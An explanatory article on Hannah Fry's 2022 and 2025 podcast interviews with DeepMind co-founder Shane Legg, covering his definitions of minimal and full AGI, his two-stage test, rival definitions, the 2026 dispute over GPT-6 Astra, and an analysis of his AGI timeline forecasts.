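# Hannah Fry's interviews with Shane Legg on defining and preparing for AGI

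## The two conversations and the terms Legg uses

Shane Legg is a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI whose abilities are general in the way human abilities are. Hannah Fry, a mathematician and broadcaster, presents the company's podcast and has interviewed Legg on it twice, in "The road to AGI" (15 February 2022) and "The Arrival of AGI" (11 December 2025). Together, the episodes cover what AGI is, how people might recognise it, when Legg expects it, how developers could make it safe, and how it would affect work and wealth.

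Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He told Fry in 2022 that ten or twelve years earlier the notion of AGI had been "lunatic fringe", and that people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away. Some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg is a director and the managing editor of the new institute, which publishes essays on AGI.

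### The two episodes

DeepMind's *The road to AGI* (2022) is a 33-minute documentary episode in which Fry's narration links several speakers. The credits list Legg with Doina Precup, David Silver and Jackson Broshear, all from DeepMind. Legg explains why he thinks AGI is possible, when it might come and what it could look like. The episode also covers MuZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, and Silver's hypothesis that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to collect a reward) could lead all the way to AGI.

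The episode's one real argument is about that hypothesis, and it is between two colleagues at DeepMind. In the excerpts transcribed in *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company's director of robotics, Raia Hadsell, says it is hard to imagine a single reward so all-consuming that it would drive a system to learn everything else. Fry took the objection to Silver, who answered that almost any reward might do if the environment was complex enough.

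By 2025 the format had changed. Legg is the only guest in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), and he and Fry talk for most of its 47 minutes. The video version seems to run longer, since the last chapter mark in Google DeepMind's description of the video is at 50:00. Going by those marks, ethics begins at about 26 minutes and society and the economy at about 40, so nearly half the conversation is about what AGI is and how current systems compare with it.

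Fry opened by telling Legg that the podcast had last spoken to him "five years ago", but Legg's first episode had come out only three years and ten months earlier. DeepMind (2022) said in a trailer that January that it had recorded the season over six months, so the first conversation probably took place in 2021. An older interview doesn't explain the figure, since the podcast began in 2019 and the credits in Google DeepMind's episode list don't name Legg in any of that year's eight episodes. Fry was most likely rounding. For comparing Legg's answers over time, the first set dates from 2021 or early 2022, before ChatGPT.

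Google DeepMind's listings show no third interview with Legg. They include ten later episodes, up to 24 November 2026. None lists Legg as a guest, though three list no guest.

### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" began as a suggestion for a book title. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on approaches to powerful AI with broad, human-level abilities. He thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the other options. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but that phrase already had another meaning in philosophy and implied that everyone else's systems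 were weak. The book came out in 2005 under Legg's title.

Legg gave Fry much the same account. Most AI research at the time was on programs that did one thing, such as playing poker or turning text into speech. Goertzel wanted to write about the older dream of a machine that could learn, reason, use language, do mathematics and perhaps paint a picture. Legg reasoned that if generality was the point, the name should include the word "general".

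Legg was thinking of AGI as a field of study. Then people began using the term online, and soon they were asking when "we" would have AGI. That question only makes sense if AGI is a kind of machine, and nobody had defined what kind. Legg said that perhaps it was a mistake not to have defined it himself. But when Fry asked him directly if he had regrets, he said no, because people had needed a way to refer to systems that were actually general. "Advanced AI" was too broad because it also covers narrow systems. AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is in some sense advanced AI and has had a large impact, but it is very narrow.

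A few years after the book, an earlier use of the phrase came to light that neither Legg nor Goertzel had known about. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had written of artificial general intelligence in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. (A machine-made transcript of the 2025 episode gives his name as "Michael Brudd".) Legg told Fry that Gubrud's definition was similar in flavour to his own because it referred to the cognitive work people do in industry and elsewhere. But Gubrud's definition requires a good deal more than Legg's lowest bar. It describes systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

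Descriptions of Legg's role in naming AGI differ across the podcast. In the 2022 episode notes, he is the man who coined the term. In 2025 Fry introduced him as the person credited with popularising it, and later in the conversation described him as one of the people who helped coin it. According to Goertzel, Legg thought of the name independently, but Gubrud had used it first, and Goertzel himself popularised it.

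Goertzel also questioned the word "general", writing that no real intelligence is totally general because every system is better at some kinds of problem than at others. Legg gets around this by using people as the standard. The machines he has in mind are "general to the extent that people's intelligence is general". He then has to specify which people he means and how much of what they can do a machine must match.

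### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

In 2025, Legg defined two thresholds and admitted that he could not define a third. He calls the lower one minimal AGI, which an AI reaches once it can manage at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do".

He argued that this bar should be neither lower nor much higher. A machine could pass a lower bar while still failing at mental tasks that anyone would expect a person to manage. Many people would fail a much higher one, and since we believe that people have some sort of general intelligence, a test of general intelligence that ordinary people fail is flawed. In practice, he said, an AI reaches minimal AGI when it no longer fails in ways that would surprise us if a person had been given the task.

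Under this definition, a system qualifies as minimal AGI only when it has no basic gaps left, however impressive it is at its best. Legg said that current models speak some 150 languages, which no human does, yet can miscount the lines that meet at one point of a diagram. He expected them to reach professional level and beyond in areas such as coding and mathematics while the basic gaps were still closing. A system could therefore do first-rate mathematics and still fall short of minimal AGI. People who cite a spectacular result as proof that AGI has arrived are using a different definition.

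The word "typically" is the definition's weak spot. A typical adult can learn a new card game, follow a quarrel between friends and pick up a job over several months, but it is not obvious where such a list ends or whose abilities should set it. Legg has a two-stage test meant to settle this in practice. The word "cognitive" excludes physical skills, such as a plumber's, from the definition.

Full AGI, the upper threshold, requires a machine to cover the full range of what human minds can do, including exceptional feats such as developing new theories in physics or creating great symphonies and literature. Legg treats it as a separate level because building an AI that can do what people typically can does not show that anyone knows how to build one capable of those feats. Such an AI may lack some ingredients of human thought at its best. He said that builders can know they have fully reached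 at least human level only when one system can do all of it.

No person meets that standard. Einstein, for example, did not compose operas as Mozart did. A machine with the whole range of human cognition would be more capable overall than any individual who has ever lived, even if some human could have done each thing it did.

Legg again used Mozart and Einstein to explain why minimal AGI might arrive without much upheaval. The typical person is neither, and is not going to invent the successor to quantum theory, so a machine that merely matches the typical person need not revolutionise the world. He described minimal AGI as a historical moment, the point at which we have to say that these machines belong in a similar category to ourselves. Others had assumed that AGI was decades away and would transform society, so they came to define it by that transformation, for instance by its effect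 on economic growth. That definition is coherent, but it makes AGI depend on how fast firms and governments adopt the technology, as well as on what the technology can do.

Legg calls the level past full AGI superintelligence. He said that, in vague terms, it means a system with the generality of an AGI that is somehow far beyond what humans can reach. He has tried several times to write a proper definition, but each attempt had significant problems, which he did not describe to Fry. One difficulty is clear from the other two levels, which are defined by comparing a machine with people. That comparison provides no standard for abilities beyond the human range.

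Legg's distinctions have not settled how the term AGI is used, even in his own institution. According to Constantin, the launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, which Legg signed with Hassabis and James Manyika of Google, uses AGI only for a system with every cognitive ability that the human brain has, which sounds much closer to full AGI than to minimal AGI. Constantin also reports that Legg told the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that it was premature to say AGI had been achieved. That is a much stronger claim if he meant minimal AGI than if he meant full AGI. Legg had complained to Fry about this confusion, saying that when he talks to people whose timelines differ from his, he often finds that they are using a different definition, and sometimes he agrees with them about what is going to happen.

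### Fry as interviewer, and whose podcast it is

Fry often restates ideas in everyday terms. When Legg mentioned the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking, she gave the example of a person who feels a rush of anger, takes a breath and chooses a different response. Sometimes the restatement is a joke. In DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis: The interview*, from the 2019 season, Hassabis described spending about a year preparing to meet a chess-playing billionaire. Fry concluded that raising money from billionaires is really simple, since you only have to study their interests for a year and come up with a genius idea.

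She also brings counterexamples, which test an argument more. She set several rivals against Legg's definition: a benchmark of 2,500 exam questions, a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen, and an AI that turns $100,000 into a million. Legg called the last of these narrow. When he suggested that machines might come to reason well about ethics, she pointed out that saving as many lives as possible is a fair rule for driverless cars but a terrible one for medicine, where a doctor cannot sacrifice one healthy patient to save five. After he guessed that 20 software engineers might soon do the work of 100, she brought the conversation back to the other 80.

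In 2025, Fry rarely pressed Legg on DeepMind's own conduct. She asked whether the company limits how quickly it releases its systems, and Legg said that it runs internal tests and may decide not to release a model. Fry asked for an example of what it tests for, got one, and moved on to society. She had gone further with Hassabis in the 2022 season, when she asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause at any point", so the podcast does allow such questions. The topics listed for an outside interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, include whether DeepMind has sped up AI's capabilities or its safety more. Fry did not raise that question with Legg in 2025.

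Fry endorsed Legg in her closing words. After an earlier comparison with the first weeks of the pandemic, she told listeners that "we are standing right on the bend of the curve" and that AGI was no longer a distant thought experiment. She added that Legg has "had a habit of being right in the past". That remark deserves some caution, since the forecast they had just discussed was for 2028 and nobody could yet check it.

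Legg's employer pays for the show. The credits on Google DeepMind's *The Podcast* end with the words "Commissioned by Google DeepMind". In the company's launch post, *Welcome to the DeepMind podcast*, Fildes and Christie (2019) wrote that DeepMind and Fry had spent a year choosing the topics together. They said the series mostly featured the company's own staff, a practical decision that they said made it easier to record interviews and test ideas. The blurb in Fry's listing for *Google DeepMind: The Podcast* reads "No hype. No spin". Fry is an experienced broadcaster with a career elsewhere, including a BBC Two programme on AI that The Irish Times' *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026) reviewed in October 2026. But in these two episodes she is interviewing the company's co-founder, on the company's podcast, about the technology it sells. The episodes are good evidence of what Legg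 thinks and how he chooses to explain it, but much weaker evidence that he is right, because nobody in the room had a reason to argue the other side.

The arrangement seems to have drawn little published criticism, and no public comment by Fry on it has turned up. Readers who discussed the 2022 season in the comments on the LessWrong post *Excerpts on AGI* criticized the guests' answers instead. One worried that Silver, who was relaxed about future AIs each pursuing its own goal, was not thinking at all about the danger of AIs with the wrong goals. Another wondered how much power Hassabis had to pause anything once Google had serious money at stake.

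## How to tell whether a machine is AGI

### Legg's two-stage test

In the 2025 episode from Google DeepMind, Legg told Fry how he would check whether a machine had reached minimal AGI, the lowest of his levels.

Testers first give the AI a suite of cognitive tasks, perhaps several thousand, for which they know how well people typically perform. A single failure disqualifies it, because it has failed at something people can do.

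If an AI passes the whole suite, a team then has a month or two to find one cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot. The team may look inside the system and try anything it likes. If the team finds such a task, the AI fails by definition. If the team finds none after months of probing, Legg would say that for most practical purposes the machine has reached minimal AGI.

An example shows why he wants both parts. Suppose testers draw 5,000 tasks at random from a large pool and the AI passes every one. If it couldn't do a share *p* of the pool, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^5000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0006, so the testers can be 95% confident that the AI fails at no more than about 0.06% of the pool. Even at that low rate, a pool of a million tasks could still include about 600 that the AI can't do. If the AI failed at one task in 10,000, the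 testers would find no failures in their sample about 61% of the time.

The bound also covers only tasks like those in the pool. If the pool has no games whose rules change halfway through, 5,000 passes are no evidence that the AI can play one. The search is meant to catch such gaps, since the team can test wherever it suspects a weakness. But a search that finds no weakness gives no error rate, and its value depends on who searched. A careless or friendly team could pass a machine that a better team would fail. Legg did not tell Fry who should choose the team.

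### Could a person pass it?

Legg wants a standard that ordinary people can meet, but his test probably doesn't set one. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, each of which 99% of adults can do, and failing one task doesn't make a person more or less likely to fail another. The share of adults who can do all 1,000 is then 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. The average adult would fail ten tasks, even though each task would look fair on its own.

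Real abilities are correlated, which raises the share of people who can do every task. In the extreme case, the same 1% of people fail everything and the other 99% pass everything. For a less extreme case, suppose nine adults in ten have a 0.1% chance of failing any given task, and the tenth has a 9.1% chance. Each task still has a 99% pass rate, but only about a third of adults can do all 1,000.

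The meaning of "typical" matters at least as much. Legg told Fry that his suite would use typical human performance, but he also spoke of basic things "we'd expect almost anybody to be able to do". If typical means the median score, about half of all people fall short on each task, and hardly anyone would reach the median on every one of thousands of tasks. If it means what almost anybody can do, the tasks are easy and failing one is odd.

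The easier reading fits Legg's purpose better, because he is looking for failures that would surprise us in a person. We aren't surprised when people slip because they are tired or distracted, so a sensible version of the test would let the AI try again and count only failures that recur. Even then, a team that spent two months studying one healthy adult would probably find some ordinary thing that the adult could not do. A machine that passed this test would have fewer gaps than most individuals, which is a higher standard than "minimal" suggests.

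Legg has accepted softer standards in two papers he co-wrote. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) says the required pass rate would be very high but would "probably not be 100%", because individual people are uneven too and we still call them generally intelligent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AGI for a system at the median human level on "most" cognitive tasks. A machine could meet that description and still fail the test he gave Fry.

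### The rival definitions

Fry asked Legg about several other ways to recognise AGI, and he had much the same objection to all of them. Builders can make a system that does a particular set of tasks but may still fail at basic things almost anybody can do.

This is a fair objection to a checklist, but people can agree on a checklist in advance, so neither builders nor critics can change the standard later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus once proposed five tasks, including understanding a film, understanding a novel and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes a later list of ten by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would count eight passes as strong evidence of generality. Legg's own suite is also a checklist, only much longer, and his test differs from theirs in the search that follows.

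Another of Marcus's five tasks was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The cook can't memorise the kitchen beforehand, so they have to find things, plan and recover from mistakes. Legg did not answer this example separately, but his definition excludes physical skills. Morris and colleagues pointed out that the task needs a robot body. A machine without one might fail even if it had all the knowledge needed to cook.

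Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions across many subjects, is easier to run and mark. It is useful for tracking progress on expert-level questions. AGI Society gives a score of 57.2%, with tools, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But most people would do very badly on the exam, so it can't show whether a machine has the abilities of a typical person. An exam also can't show whether a machine would get better at a job over six months.

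Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, proposed the test of turning $100,000 into $1 million. An advantage of this test is that it requires months of planning and action in the real world, where exam technique doesn't help. Legg replied that many people would struggle to pass it, while a trading algorithm might pass it and be able to do nothing else. Morris and colleagues also worried that a system whose only goal was profit might pursue it in harmful ways.

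The most serious rival definition is OpenAI's, whose charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It offers a yardstick and concerns the effect of AI that many people care about most. Morris and colleagues objected that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They also noted that economic value depends on deployment, which law and custom could delay.

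A machine could meet either definition without meeting the other. One that matched typical people at everything would meet Legg's, but it might outperform few professionals and so not meet OpenAI's. A machine that outperformed people at most paid work would meet OpenAI's definition, but not Legg's if it couldn't follow a quarrel between friends.

### Levels and faculties

Morris and colleagues rated systems on performance and generality instead of drawing a single line between AGI and everything else. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level. Their examples date from 2023.

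| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
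| Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold | None |

"Levels of AGI" places Legg's definition at "Competent AGI" and OpenAI's nearer to "Exceptional AGI", two levels higher. It compares machines with adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine's written English is judged against that of fluent, literate people. On many tasks, this is a harder test than matching a typical member of the public.

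The paper contains an early form of the two-stage test. It says that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not AGI. Testers should keep adding new tasks, and at some point any remaining failures would be too specialised to matter. The paper leaves open which tasks to use and what share of them a system must pass.

Google DeepMind returned to the choice of tasks in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another paper Legg co-wrote, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these.

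Under their protocol, testers give an AI many tasks for each faculty and keep the questions private so developers can't train on them. An independent third party audits the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education takes the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. The testers work out what percentage of the sample the AI outperforms on each faculty. An AI below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness. An AI at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

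This protocol is a much better specified version of Legg's task suite, but it is also less strict. A faculty score combines many tasks, so an AI can do very badly on one and still beat the median, and the protocol has no stage that searches for such failures. Few people would beat the median on all ten faculties, though. If scores on them were independent, only one person in 1,024 would.

Nobody could run the whole protocol when the paper appeared, because there were few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced that the company was launching a public hackathon to build more.

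### The weaknesses Legg named

In December 2025, Legg gave Fry three examples of things that people do easily and AI did badly. The most important was continual learning, the way a new employee picks up a job over time. Legg thought more data alone would not fix this. A system might need to store new information in something like an episodic memory, and later train that information back into the underlying model.

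The closest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI in unfamiliar environments and has it work out the goal without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. AGI Society reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

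These large gains, made in six months, have largely removed the short-term part of the learning weakness Legg complained about. An AI that keeps its own working can now learn an unfamiliar environment about as efficiently as a person. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test long-term learning, such as whether the AI still has the skill a month later or builds on it in the next job. Burnell and colleagues noted in March that many systems learn only during training or from the material in front of them.

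Legg's other two examples were visual. When people see a red car and a blue car, they allow for distance and can tell that the one that looks smaller may be the bigger car. AI was less reliable at this, and it also miscounted the lines in diagrams. Legg expected that training data requiring visual reasoning would help. No published scores were found for the latest models on either exact task. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, is at best indirect evidence, since finding a button on a screen differs from judging size in perspective. Anyone with a current model and a few dozen diagrams could test the counting problem in an afternoon.

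### The September 2026 dispute

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had been moving closer to declaring AGI for months. Fortune (2026) covered the stir over Huang's remarks about AGI on Lex Fridman's podcast in March. In April, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) quoted Brockman as saying he was "70 to 80% there".

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's official account did not use the term "AGI" (The Next Web, 2026). Three days later, Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that he pointed to the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra, and that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial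 incentive to say so.

AGI Society found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman had cited the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark, but the foundation said after testing Astra that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". An Australian Computer Society article quotes this statement. In the same article, the computer scientist Toby Walsh said that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

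There is a better case for Huang and Brockman's position than the one they made. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argued that critics keep changing the criteria, and that several of Marcus's ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Legg's reasoning supports part of this complaint, since he also rejects a standard that many people would fail. But relaxing the requirement for brilliance doesn't excuse a machine that lacks a basic ability.

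Legg answered both men by telling the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI. According to a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), he granted that the models could do some impressive things but judged that Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition. He also stood by his forecast for minimal AGI, whose date was still in the future. That strongly suggests he thought Astra had not reached even minimal AGI, his lowest level.

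Legg has a commercial interest as well, because he works for one of OpenAI's main competitors. His verdict, like Brockman's, was a personal judgement, and no one has published a run of the two-stage test on Astra. Under his rules, he could have settled the matter by naming one ordinary cognitive task that people can typically do and Astra cannot, but the summary of his remarks doesn't include one.

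## When Legg expects AGI, and what would follow

### The dated record

Around the turn of the century, Legg was already predicting AGI for 2025. In a year-end blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) replaced that single date with a spread of probabilities. The table lists this forecast and the later ones.

| Date and place | Forecast | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* | Most likely year (mode) about 2025, expected value 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 | "roughly human level AGI" |
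| 2011, emailed questionnaire | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Human-level machine intelligence, if no catastrophe halts progress |
| 31 December 2011, blog | Log-normal curve with mean 2028 and mode 2025 | Human-level AGI, barring something like a nuclear war |
| February 2022, Fry's first episode | "about a 50-50 chance" somewhere "around 2030-ish" | AGI |
| 2023, Dwarkesh Podcast | 50% by 2028 | A machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can |
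| December 2025, Fry's second episode | 50% by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later | Minimal AGI |
| September 2026, *Financial Times* | 50% by 2028, unchanged | Minimal AGI |
| 25 November 2026, unconfirmed | 65% before 2028 | Presumably minimal AGI |

No post by Legg or report in an established outlet has been found that confirms the 65% figure in the last row, so any conclusion based on it is provisional.

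The year 2028 appears in almost every row, but with two meanings. In both blog posts it was Legg's mean, the average of all possible years weighted by their probability. In the questionnaire, and again from 2023, it was his median, the date by which he thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive. A long tail of late dates pulls the mean above the median, so a forecast with such a tail and a mean of 2028 has a somewhat earlier median. Legg noticed the tail's effect in 2009, when he found that the probability he gave to the 2030s had raised his mean to 2028.

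### Why he chose those years

Legg's 2009 argument began with computing power. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years and extended the trend to about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that a lack of computing power was unlikely to prevent AGI. More computing power would still help, because researchers could search for the right algorithms faster and make do with less efficient ones.

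Legg looked for clues about the algorithms in neuroscience, which he was then studying at University College London. There was evidence that the brain uses temporal difference learning, a method AI researchers already used, in which a system corrects each prediction by comparing it with the next one. He reasoned that every such match narrows the search, because the brain's design is known to work.

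The cortex was the hard part, and Legg doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon enough to be much use. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten years. He was broadly right that learned models would fill this role, although today's language models don't use several of the techniques he listed, such as liquid computation and slow feature analysis.

Legg explained his view with a different emphasis in 2023, telling the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had formed it in about 2001 after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially, which would reward anyone who found algorithms that could use them at scale. Better algorithms would in turn make computing power and data more valuable and attract more investment. He calculated that during the 2020s developers would be able to train models on more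 data than a person takes in over a lifetime. This account fits what happened better than the neuroscience does, but the 2009 post doesn't include the argument about data, and Legg gave the account after large language models had arrived.

In the first comment under the 2009 post, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI's future, raised a good objection. He asked whether most people with similar ability and knowledge would put their predictions in the same narrow band. It seemed they would not, in which case Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed before he could be 90% confident in an 18-year window.

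Legg answered that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and also thought about exponential growth in computing. The few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that selection bias probably affected both whom he asked and who studied all three. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience who strongly disagreed, especially with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied, adding that Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, was unlikely to help much with AGI.

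Shulman made the stronger argument. Legg's reply limits the relevant experts to people who already share most of his premises. Legg was also less confident in his 2011 questionnaire answers than he had been in 2009. If his 2009 range left equal chances at each end, it implied a 95% chance of AGI by 2036, whereas in 2011 he gave a 90% chance by 2050.

### Was he "incredibly consistent"?

Fry told Legg in 2025 that he had stayed "incredibly consistent" for over a decade, and he pointed her to his 2009 blog. His central dates for AGI have all fallen between 2025 and about 2030, which is unusual given how much the field changed over those 16 years.

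The clearest exception to Legg's 2028 estimate is on Fry's own podcast. In her first episode, as excerpted in the LessWrong post *Excerpts on AGI*, he said he had "always felt" that there was an even chance of AGI by around 2030. He added that if AGI did not come within a decade, it might take three decades or so. The two-year difference is small, and his "ish" covers some of it.

A larger difference is in what he was forecasting. The 2009 post refers to "roughly human level AGI", and in 2011 Legg called "human level" a rather vague term. By 2023 he was using the definition he now calls minimal AGI. The forecast has hardly moved if the old target meant much the same, but it has slipped if the target was closer to full AGI, which covers the best of human thought. Full AGI three to six years after 2028 would arrive between 2031 and 2034, later than his original mean.

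The deadlines also differ, since "by 2028" may include all of that year, while "before 2028" stops at the end of 2027. Legg told Fry in December 2025 that minimal AGI could take one year or five, and guessed "probably about two or so". Two years from then is around the end of 2027, so he may have meant the start of 2028 all along.

### Why 50% is no longer the same forecast

Legg's unchanged figure implies that he has become more confident AGI will arrive in the time that remains. Similarly, someone who gives a 50% chance of rain by Friday, and still says 50% on Thursday night when it hasn't rained, has become much more confident that it will rain on Friday. Legg's post of 31 December 2011 makes it possible to estimate how much more confident he has become.

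The calculation that follows is new and is not Legg's own. A log-normal curve has two parameters, μ and σ. Its mode is e^(μ − σ²) and its mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). Dividing the mean by the mode leaves e^(3σ²/2), so

σ² = (2/3) ln(mean/mode).

A mode of 2025 is 13 years from the start of 2012, and a mean of 2028 is 16 years from it. That makes σ² = (2/3) ln(16/13), or about 0.138, and σ about 0.372. The median is 13 × e^0.138, or about 14.9 years, which falls near the end of 2026.

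On this curve AGI had a 43.1% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and a 63.6% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If it had not arrived by the end of 2025, the chance of its arriving in the next three years was

(0.636 − 0.431) / (1 − 0.431) ≈ 36%.

Legg told Fry 50%. If he meant the start of 2028, the figure to compare with his 50% is only 25%.

The curve gives a 49.8% chance of AGI by late November 2026 and a 57.4% chance by the start of 2028. If AGI had still not arrived by that November, its chance of arriving before 2028 was (0.574 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498), or about 15%. Holding at 50% was therefore already an upward revision. The November figure of 65%, if it is genuine, is a very large one, raising the odds about tenfold from the curve's 15%.

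These results assume that Legg counted in years from the start of 2012, that each year he named means 1 January, that the target has stayed the same and that nobody has yet built AGI. Using the middle of each year instead changes the results by only a percentage point or two. The assumption about the target matters more, because if minimal AGI is easier than what he had in mind in 2011, that explains some of the increase. His questionnaire answers, however, suggest a larger revision. They describe a wider spread, and a log-normal curve fitted to them gives slightly under 20% instead of 36%.

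The increase is reasonable if the evidence for it is strong enough. In 2011 there were no large language models, and Legg had to allow for the possibility that deep learning would fail. But he has not published a new curve or said which results changed his mind, so nobody else can check whether the size of the increase is justified.

### What other forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, does publish its reasons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that their median dates for an "automated coder" had moved more than a year earlier in three months. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the post lists the new data and changed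 estimates behind the move.

The group revised its forecast again on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AIs will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

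That second forecast is far bolder than Legg's, although the percentages are similar. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is well past minimal AGI and sounds more like full AGI, which Legg told Fry to expect three to six years later. The disagreement is mainly about how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and colleagues relied most on estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and calculated from them that AI was already speeding up progress at one leading lab by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They wrote the update quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. If they are right about the acceleration, Legg's gap of three to six years looks too long.

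Ege Erdil, a more sceptical forecaster, debated Kokotajlo later that month. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. These forecasts are compatible with Legg's, since minimal AGI could arrive in 2028 without an explosion and long before machines do all human work.

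The latest predicted date for AGI comes from a panel of experts and practised forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's median date was 2050 when it was surveyed in April and May. The panel's AGI must outperform experts in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Legg's minimal AGI has no cost limit and needs no expert-level work, but it must be able to do everything people typically can, whereas the panel's may fail at a tenth of the tasks. These definitions explain some of the difference in dates, but probably not all of it.

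Legg's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that he expected AGI by 2028 or 2029, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported in October. If he was using the definition in the essay he and Legg signed, he expects full AGI at least two years before Legg's central estimate.

### Has Legg "had a habit of being right"?

A single 50% forecast can't show whether a forecaster is usually right or wrong. Legg made the point himself in 2023, when he imagined somebody telling him in 2029 that he had been wrong and answered, "Come on, I said 50% chance." That is fair, but he also couldn't take much credit if AGI had arrived by then.

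The outcome could still help people choose between Legg's forecast and someone else's. Suppose a rival had given AGI a 10% chance by 2028. If AGI arrives by then, the result favours Legg's 50% forecast by five to one. If it doesn't, the result favours the rival's by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to one. People would need many forecasts from Legg with clear outcomes to learn whether things he calls 50% likely happen about half the time.

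Two of Legg's older predictions can be checked. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest supercomputer at the end of 2020, reached about 4.4 × 10^17 calculations a second on the standard benchmark, a little under half of what he had predicted. The American supercomputer Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022. On 31 December 2011, Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019, separate systems had each of these skills. DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, handled text, images, games and robot control in one model, but not sound. Legg was right about the direction both times, but his dates were about two years too early.

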